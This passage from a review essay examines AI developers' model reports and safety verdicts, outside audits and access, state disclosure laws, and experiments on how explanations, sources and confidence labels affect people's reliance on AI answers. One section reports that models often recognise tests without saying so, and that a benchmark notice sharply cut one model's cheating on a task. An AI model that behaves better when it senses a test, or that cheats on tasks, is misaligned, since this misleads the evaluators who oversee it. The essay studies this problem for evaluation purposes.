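Stein-Perlman also thinks developers underestimate their models because their tests don't bring out the models' full abilities. After Meta reported weak results on some hacking tests, other researchers repeated them with a better setup, and the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta's verdict was right even though its tests could not support it. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several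 attempts and got about 0.72. Extra attempts matter because a model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

He admits that he cherry-picked these examples, because developers publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that elicitation can change a score enormously, but not how often it has changed a verdict.

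Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) carried out a more methodical review in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They compared three model reports with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities that McCaslin and others had published that year. Its criteria cover the threat behind a test, the test's design and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline such as human performance, and the interpretation of the results. STREAM has 28 criteria, but Reed and colleagues counted 23 because some are alternatives to each other. For most tests, two of the reviewers scored the report independently. All three reviewers then settled any disagreements and sent their conclusions to the companies for comment.

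Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly satisfied 11 of 23 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied at most 5 of 19 for any test. OpenAI's o3 report satisfied 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Combining the best example of each criterion from the three reports raises the total to 16 of 23, so developers could improve their reports a good deal just by adopting each other's practices.

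No report met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of the results that would prove its conclusion wrong. Stein-Perlman had complained about the last omission.

Small omissions can change how a result looks. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which made o3 look no better. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which a model must identify all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

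Human baselines need the same care. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to DeepMind's results, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, which biases that comparison in Gemini's favor.

STREAM measures how much a developer reports, so a full score doesn't show that the developer's verdict is correct. This version leaves out uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with or without a model's help, although these may be the best evidence on whether a model helps novices. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, while some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little for the checklist to assess.

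### Model reports in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research centre CETaS also published assessments. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) regard this as the most cooperative disclosure currently observable, but conclude that outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key sections and relied largely on its own methods.

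Later reports give more of the reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

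OpenAI argued that o3 did not yet have the dangerous capability, whereas Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1 has it, at least at the lower level. Anthropic releases the model to the public with safeguards that are supposed to block requests to use that capability. Checking this decision therefore requires evidence about the safeguards as well as the model's capabilities.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, gave the same verdict and a reason for it. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. This is more explanation than OpenAI offered for o3, but it makes the new verdict depend on the earlier verdict, which Anthropic was not sure about. If those weaknesses were less of an obstacle than Anthropic thought, both verdicts are wrong.

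The Opus 5.5 report also gives outsiders a clearer idea of what kind of result would change Anthropic's mind about automated AI research. Anthropic says its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, though outsiders can't check the measurement.

Evidence other than test scores can matter too. In the Mythos 5.1 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests. A checklist like STREAM, which deals with individual benchmarks, would not have covered these incidents.

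### What should accompany a verdict

Suppose the hospital receives two reports on a model, one by the developer and one by an outside tester whom the developer paid. STREAM would give it little information about the outside tester's independence. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of background information to fill this gap. An audit card lists who did the assessment, what they assessed and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also includes the reasons for the main choices, along with their assumptions and limitations.

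Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a thorough account. The reports scored highest on limitations, with an average of 1.30, and on what the testers had assessed, with 1.25. They averaged 0.35 on access and resources, and 0.15 on the selection and payment of the assessors, where 17 of the 20 reports gave no information and the other three gave the minimum. Several of the 17 came from outside bodies such as METR, a research group that tests AI models, and the UK institute. The scores don't measure the quality of the testing. For example, a report could get full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed the work.

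Vishwarupe and colleagues start from the claim instead. They distinguish five types and list what a reviewer would need to check each:

| Type of claim | Example | Materials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in a test | Prompts, judging method, scoring rules, model version |
| Effect of alignment training | Training cuts toxic output by 80% | Training settings, the reward model used in training, testing process, the model before this training |
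| Red-team summary | Outside testers who tried to misuse the model found no added weapons risk above the threshold | Testing protocol, threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to get round its safeguards | The attempts, the written principles used in training, scoring rules, model version |
| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, scoring criteria, assessors' qualifications |

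Even if a developer published every prompt behind the 94%, readers might not be able to tell whether 94% is enough. They would also need an argument about what happens in the other 6% of cases.

The proposal would have NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require papers to list such claims, with the materials for each. Authors would normally publish the materials. If publication would create a serious risk, they would instead show the materials to a confidential panel or to approved auditors. If even that were too dangerous, they could still mention the result but could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

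This last rule penalizes secrecy without forcing anyone to publish a dangerous test. A conference can enforce it by rejecting papers, but it has no control over the model reports that companies put on their own websites.

The list loosely resembles Sauron's receipts, which tie each verdict on an agent's work to particular log entries. A program can look up a log entry, but someone has to judge whether a score on a virology test justifies a claim about weapons.

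### Giving outsiders access

Outside testers can fill some of the gaps if developers let them see enough. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test it, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out. They propose three levels of access:

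| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Some view of the internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full view of the internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

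Giving testers more access mainly reduces the chance that they miss a dangerous ability. It can also prevent false alarms, since testers with more time can repeat a surprising result before they report it.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) rank audits by how much confidence they justify, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole, including how it makes decisions about safety. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

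They also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. A company may update a model or its safeguards within days of an audit, just as a manufacturer may revise its prescribing information after a checker has cited it.

Access is worth less if the tester needs the developer's goodwill. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about AI safety still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outsiders who work inside AI companies. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, to publish their methods, findings and the nature of their access, and not to accept payment that depends on what they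 find.

The forum also has a longer set of rules, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules have serious loopholes. Their check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. They also can't deal with an evaluator who softens a report in the hope that the company will invite her back. Publishing the evidence would help, because readers could compare a softened conclusion with the findings behind it.

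### Access is not evidence

By September 2026, leading AI companies had promised to give outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results are useful. Access alone does not ensure this, since an evaluator could spend a month inside a company and publish only one sentence agreeing that the model is safe, which would give the public a second verdict but no new evidence.

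*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues in detail for publishing evidence about AI risk. Cotra works at METR and is mainly concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and no company's claims cover all the important questions. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. She therefore wants outside investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can.

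She sees three benefits. Competing companies could learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which they rarely do in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from going faster, could help set standards. And other experts could judge the evaluators. If a company hired a lenient one, they could see from the report that the investigation was weak.

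Cotra's own example is a report METR published in August 2026 on its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report had an appendix on methods but did not include METR's prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Readers still have to trust that METR is not lying, but they don't have to accept its judgement on hard scientific questions.

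Brundage and colleagues are more doubtful about what publication can do. They argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so the public needs auditors who can see everything and report their conclusions. Cotra agrees that complete openness is impossible. The two sides disagree mostly about how much a reader can do with partial evidence, and whether companies' claims are definite enough for an auditor to confirm. On the second point, Cotra seems right about 2025, when an auditor of the o3 report would have had no stated inference to check. An auditor of the Opus 5.5 report could at least examine the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying.

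The objections to openness apply more to some kinds of evidence than to others. A detailed protocol for testing weapons knowledge might help someone build a weapon. Publishing all of a test's questions can also ruin the test, because later models may train on them. Reed and colleagues answer that readers could learn a lot about a test's difficulty and relevance from a single example, redacted if necessary. STREAM also gives credit for withheld details if a third party confirms them.

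Trade secrets are at risk mainly when outsiders get deep access. Even the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can reveal facts about its size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with restricted software interfaces, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms, as other industries do. These measures take staff time, and a developer may have few people who know how to set them up. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person to reduce the work.

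None of this explains why a developer would leave out how it got from a score to a verdict. "We would reconsider if the model scored above 70%" contains no recipe or trade secret, and Stein-Perlman thinks such statements should be easy to provide. A better excuse is that the science is immature, so a developer may not know which score would indicate danger, and a precise threshold could suggest knowledge that nobody has. In that case the report could say so, and readers would give the verdict less weight.

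### When the model recognises a test

All test scores depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model able to recognise tests could appear harmless in them and act differently after release. Reading what the model writes may not reveal that it has recognised a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested and did not always put this into words.

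Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is aware of being tested but does not say so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model for this purpose. One copy turns the internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a description in words. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description carries more information about the numbers. Using this method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a plausible description can be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

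*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2 measures the model's awareness of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examines each transcript from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no sign of test awareness, 2 to 5 means that the signs are weak or unconnected to anything the model does, and 6 or more means that awareness shaped a concrete choice.

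| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Readers could not have worked out these figures from the model's written answers alone. But cheema objects that the report gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anyone correcting the audit's results would need that estimate. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 2% of the cases it took to be real and 0.5% of those where awareness of a test shaped its choices (both rates are invented). The audit would show misbehaviour in (57% × 2%) + (43% × 0.5%), or about 1.4% of cases. If the model treated everything as real after release, the audit would have understated the true rate by nearly a third. But the published 43% is also consistent with awareness having no effect on misbehaviour, in which case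 the results would need no correction.

Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested and then repeating the test gives better evidence than comparing the two groups of transcripts, because a scenario that looks artificial may differ from a realistic one in other ways. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes such experiments. Researchers inhibited the internal signals of test awareness, then repeated audits of behaviour and tests of deception and biology knowledge. This approach also comes closer to the standard of Lee and colleagues, who want an interpretation of a model's workings to predict how it will behave.

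Outsiders can run a cruder version by changing the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, and in some runs began the prompt with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. If they hold up more widely, low cheating rates in obvious tests will be weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

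Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to models' internals. Without that access, they can repeat an experiment like peralice's but can't verify the 43% figure.

### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results in the report, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a safety framework that describes how they set and assess their risk thresholds. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions as far as possible and keep the unredacted version for five years.

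New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires a developer to publish test questions, traces or individual scores, so a company can comply with both and still leave readers unable to check its verdict.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The auditors may see much of the underlying evidence, but the public will get only the summaries. Compliance audits mainly test whether a company followed its own rules, so a developer that set a lenient threshold for biological risk and applied it consistently could presumably pass.

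## Experiments with the general public

Most people see AI verdicts in warning labels on headlines or in chatbot answers rather than in model reports, and they often decide what to believe within seconds. These decisions are much easier to study than a company's decision to release a model, because researchers can show the same outputs to hundreds of people, randomly assign each person to a different display, and compare how many right and wrong outputs each group accepts.

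### Warnings with and without reasons

The simplest kind of experiment adds an explanation to the verdict. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) asked 1,473 American social media users to rate, from 1 to 6, how likely they were to share each of 20 headlines, half of which were false. Some participants saw no warnings. Others saw each false headline with a warning that attributed the verdict to a system combining AI with ratings by ordinary people. The rest saw the same warnings with an explanation of how that system works.

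The main measure was the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones. Without warnings, the gap was 0.27 points. The plain warning widened it by 0.14 points, and the warning with an explanation widened it by 0.22. The extra 0.08 points may be due to chance, since the researchers estimated an 11% probability that the explanation added nothing or narrowed the gap. Both groups with warnings had read a description of the system before they started, so the explanation partly repeated what they already knew.

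The explanation was the same under every warning and gave no reason why a particular headline was false. Both kinds of warning appear to have reduced the sharing of false headlines by about 0.16 points. If the explanation had an extra effect, it probably came from people becoming slightly more willing to share the headlines that had no warning.

Every false headline carried a warning, and every warning was correct. Someone who simply followed the labels would have appeared to have perfect judgement, so the experiment can't distinguish better judgement from greater obedience. It also gives another reason not to use trust as a substitute measure for behaviour, because people reported no more trust in the warnings that came with an explanation. In an earlier experiment that Epstein and colleagues describe, invented details about a machine-learning system helped people detect false news, even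 though people trusted the system less.

Community notes give reasons specific to the post. Volunteers on X, and more recently on Meta's platforms, write these short texts, which appear with a misleading post once enough raters who usually disagree have found them helpful. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that the notes usually supply missing context rather than verdicts such as "false". Notes that cite trustworthy or unbiased sources tend to get higher helpfulness ratings.

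Those ratings don't show whether readers judge posts better. Experts' warning labels also reduce belief in misinformation, even among sceptics. Augenstein and colleagues call for a direct comparison of the two approaches. It would have to separate the effect of who writes the message from the effect of its format, since a professional fact-checker could write a note and volunteers could attach a flag without an explanation.

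### Passages compared with an AI's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly compared evidence with an AI's explanation. An AI model extracted five facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from each of three popular science articles about threatened animals. The researchers asked 162 people in the United States to judge whether each of the 15 answers was correct. The model's original answers were all right, so the researchers asked it for plausible mistakes, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. About 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

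Each person could open only one kind of help: the full article, the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, or an explanation by an AI model. Each group had 54 people.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
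| Usefulness of the help (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The differences in correct judgements were not statistically reliable. On that measure alone, the explanation looks like a good bargain, because it saved 20 seconds per answer and cost at most a few points of accuracy. But accuracy combines two kinds of error, and the share of answers accepted makes it possible to separate them. If R is the share of right answers that people accepted and W the share of wrong ones, then:

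accepted = 0.7 × R + 0.3 × W

correct = 0.7 × R + 0.3 × (1 − W)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives W = (accepted − correct + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. For the explanation group, that is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.6. The same calculation for all three groups gives these derived figures, rounded at the end:

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
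| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Discrimination | 65 points | 65 points | 39 points |

The calculation assumes that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group. If the share was 28% or 32%, the figures for errors caught would change by little more than two points. Irons and colleagues also analysed the wrong answers separately and again found that people with the explanation caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups. The differences were large.

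The explanation group accepted nearly all of the AI's answers, and their own ratings showed no sign of a problem. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups, and they rated the explanation as more useful than people with the full article rated the article. They trusted the explanation no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, but they had more trust in the AI whose answers they were checking.

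How much this matters depends on how common errors are. If each group's acceptance rates stayed the same, people with the explanation would make more correct decisions than people with the full article when fewer than about 18% of answers were wrong, but they would still miss 60% of the errors.

The researchers generated the explanations by telling the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether the answer was right or wrong. However, they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. People therefore read a one-sided argument believing it was an independent check. Sometimes the model did not follow its instructions and explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The researchers kept those explanations, which may account for some of the errors that people caught. The result counts against rationales that defend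 a verdict whatever the evidence, but a checker that really tried to find mistakes might do better.

The passages had a weakness too, since three paragraphs may not be enough evidence to check a summary of a whole article. For simple answers, such as a location, the kind of help made no reliable difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the passages, though that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People with the passages accepted fewer of these longer answers than people with the full article, possibly because they rejected what they couldn't confirm.

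Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had barely opened the help they were given, and replaced anyone whose responses were excluded on two or more of the three articles. The figures therefore describe people who look at the evidence, not those who ignore the passages and so can't benefit from them.

### An explanation next to the evidence

In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, by contrast, a rationale did no measurable harm. The full results for the three groups were:

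| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty score only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| With a rationale for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| With a rationale for the system's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how participants used the verdicts were not statistically reliable, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Each group judged about 280 wrong verdicts, so by a rough calculation the margin of error on the four-point rise in the second row is about eight points either way.

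Irons and colleagues replaced the evidence with an explanation, whereas Warren and colleagues added an explanation to evidence that everyone could open with a click. All but three of their 208 participants opened at least one document, so most people who read a misleading rationale had some chance to notice that it was misleading. Several wrote that a mismatch between the rationale and the documents had helped them find the system's mistakes.

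The rationales also differed. In the fact-checking experiment, they cited and quoted numbered documents, so readers knew where to look. People who doubted a verdict in that experiment could also choose to do more research, which is easier than declaring an answer wrong. Any of these differences might explain the contrast, and neither experiment can show which mattered most.

The documents were available in every condition, so the experiment could not show whether they protected people from the influence of the rationales. People said they had used this evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information, which shows that they valued it. Testing whether it improved their judgement would have required a group without documents.

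The design also pushed participants to pay attention to the AI. In an early trial, the researchers asked whether each claim was true, and participants focused on the documents and largely ignored the system. The researchers therefore asked instead whether participants would use the system's prediction, and limited them to five minutes per claim. When a short claim comes with two short documents, people may hardly need the AI's verdict.

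The certainty score had a clearer effect than the rationales. People used 62.6% of the verdicts that came with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. The researchers had balanced the claims to make the system right equally often at both levels, so the score did not indicate which verdicts were right.

### Sources people can click

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) included a group that got no evidence, which an experiment needs to show whether evidence helps. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half of the time. The response was either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, links to three web pages, or both.

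Here an answer counts as accepted if the participant gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
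| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people would have guessed anyway.

Adding sources to a bare answer made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation made them accept more of both. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. When answers already had sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by nearly nine points.

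Even with sources, people did only slightly better than chance. One reason is that participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants agreed with it 63% of the time if they opened a source, 76% if they had sources but didn't open them, and about 80% if they had no sources. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the figures don't prove that opening them helped.

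Simply seeing a link also affected people. Some wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources. That reaction is useful only if systems cite sources more often when they are right, but in this experiment right and wrong answers had sources equally often.

The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one had a good chance of finding the correct answer. Links would have helped less with the news chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues audited, because the cited page often supported the wrong answer.

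Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which could have alerted people to the error. For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

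Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions themselves, so the three questions with contradictory explanations may also differ from the others in other ways. Even if the effect is real, it is modest, because most people still accepted an answer that simple arithmetic would have refuted. As the researchers suggest, a program could highlight contradictions, but this would help only when an explanation contains one, and a better model may produce wrong answers with consistent reasons.

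People's ratings were again a poor guide to their accuracy. When Theta was wrong, more than three quarters of the people shown an explanation and sources accepted its answer. Yet adding them raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.61 out of 7, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 26%.

### The steps behind a number

When a chatbot calculates a figure from data, there may be no passage to quote as evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for such figures. In its example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of an online shop's mobile visitors from South Africa put something in their basket and then left. A reader who moves the cursor over the figure sees how the system selected the shop's South African mobile visitors, found that 67.3% had put something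 in their basket and 36% had gone to the checkout, and subtracted the second percentage from the first.

Two experiments with 90 people each tested the display. The participants' jobs involved data analysis, so they were probably better prepared than the general public. They rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 to +3. One group saw only the statements, another also saw the program code and its output, and the third saw the steps of the calculation.

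In the first experiment, all the statements were true. The average rating was 0.93 without evidence, 2.44 with the code and 2.55 with the steps. This alone is little evidence of how well participants judged the statements, because anything that made the chatbot look more impressive could also have raised the ratings.

The second experiment included four false statements. In one, the chatbot said that a shop had "over 2,000 times" as many sessions from the United States as from Colombia, when the calculation gave 1,844.

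| Display | Average rating of true statements | Average rating of false statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Steps, with errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

The strong result in the last row may not be due to the evidence alone, because the display also revealed the answers. It marked every false claim in red, along with the figure that contradicted it, and never marked a true one, so participants could have rated all ten statements correctly by looking only at the colours. To separate the effect of the steps from that of the red marks, the researchers would have needed one group that saw only the steps and another that saw only the marks. It would also be useful to know what people do when the red mark is in the wrong place.

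The code is a better test of evidence, since nothing in it labelled the false statements. It raised ratings of true statements and lowered ratings of false ones, although 16 of the 30 people who saw it had little or no programming experience. The printed results probably helped, since comparing 2,000 with 1,844 takes no programming skill. But the average rating of false statements was still close to neutral, and one participant wrote that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs and calculations".

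Both groups read the same false statements, but people who saw the errors in red rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 0.77, compared with 1.80 for people who saw the code. A company choosing the display that made its chatbot seem more reliable would have picked the code, which hid more mistakes. Law and colleagues measured only ratings, so people who recognised an error might still not have acted on it.

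### Labels on a screenshot

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) was the largest of these experiments and found the smallest effects. It showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one conversation with a chatbot, about caring for a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the conversations contained a wrong answer. In the medical example, the wrong answer was a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

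Some screenshots showed the answer alone, and others added one of five indicators:

- a label that said the chatbot's confidence was high or low
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons that represented sources
- source icons together with wording that expressed high or low confidence

People rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong answers 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. The type of indicator accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in these ratings, and no two types differed reliably. In such a large sample, a statistical test can detect effects too small to matter.

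The level of confidence mattered slightly more than the way it was displayed. High confidence raised the accuracy rating by 0.15 points compared with low confidence, about as much as a right answer did compared with a wrong one. The researchers had assigned the level at random, and its effect did not differ reliably between right and wrong answers. As in the fact-checking experiment, an uninformative confidence signal made outputs more acceptable to people without helping them choose between outputs.

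After participants gave their ratings, the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Correctness then had a very large effect on trust, while the type of indicator no longer had a reliable one. People who had seen high confidence on a wrong answer lost the most trust. A developer that displays confidence scores therefore risks losing users' trust if the scores are poor. But in everyday life nobody reveals the right answer soon afterwards, so users may not notice.

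These results are weak evidence against providing sources. Participants saw a static picture with a row of icons, so they could not open any source, and the icons could influence them only by being there. Each participant saw only one conversation and had no decision to make. The paper's interviews and survey suggest that people want sources they can inspect.

### Better judgement or more acceptance

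Three of the experiments measured decisions on both right and wrong outputs. The next table shows their results on the same scale, using the derived figures for Irons and colleagues. Each row gives the percentage-point change between two displays.

| Experiment | Change to the display | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Sources added to a bare answer | +6 | −10 | +16 |
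| Kim and colleagues | Sources added to an explanation | +2 | −6 | +8 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation added to a bare answer | +11 | +5 | +6 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation added to sources | +7 | +9 | −2 |
| Warren and colleagues | Rationale for the verdict added to available documents | +3 | +4 | −1 |
| Warren and colleagues | Rationale for uncertainty added to available documents | −1 | −3 | +2 |
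| Irons and colleagues | Passages instead of the full article | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Irons and colleagues | AI explanation instead of the full article | +7 | +33 | −26 |

Links to accurate sources improved discrimination, even though most people didn't open them. Retrieved passages made people stricter with both right and wrong answers. People discriminated as well with the passages as with the full article and took 28% less time, which helps anyone with hundreds of answers to check. The program code in Law and colleagues' second experiment also helped people tell true statements from false ones, at least in their ratings. In all these cases, people had something to compare with the claim.

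An AI's argument for its own answer mostly raised acceptance. It was most harmful when it replaced the evidence and made no detectable difference when the evidence was one click away. Confidence scores also raised acceptance, but only because the researchers had made them unrelated to whether the system was right. A score that is usually higher when the system is right should help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but neither experiment tested such a score.

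Explanations can give people a case for and a case against a claim, much as Miller recommends. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which this seemed to reduce overreliance without eliminating it. Methods that reduce overreliance are not always an improvement. In a study that Warren, Eser and colleagues cite, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

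None of these experiments compared a bare verdict with a verdict shown beside a short quoted passage, which is the display most like the pharmacist's evidence record. Irons and colleagues had no group that saw only the answers, and Kim and colleagues offered links to whole web pages, which take longer to read than a quotation. The benefit of quoting the passage might be larger than the 16 points for links, because readers would see the evidence without clicking, or smaller, because a single quotation can leave out a sentence that changes its meaning.

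The position of the evidence may also matter. In the fact-checking experiment, showing a rationale reduced the share of people who opened every document from 83% to a little over half. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the sources or placing them above the explanation, so that people see the evidence first.

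## Experiments with clinicians

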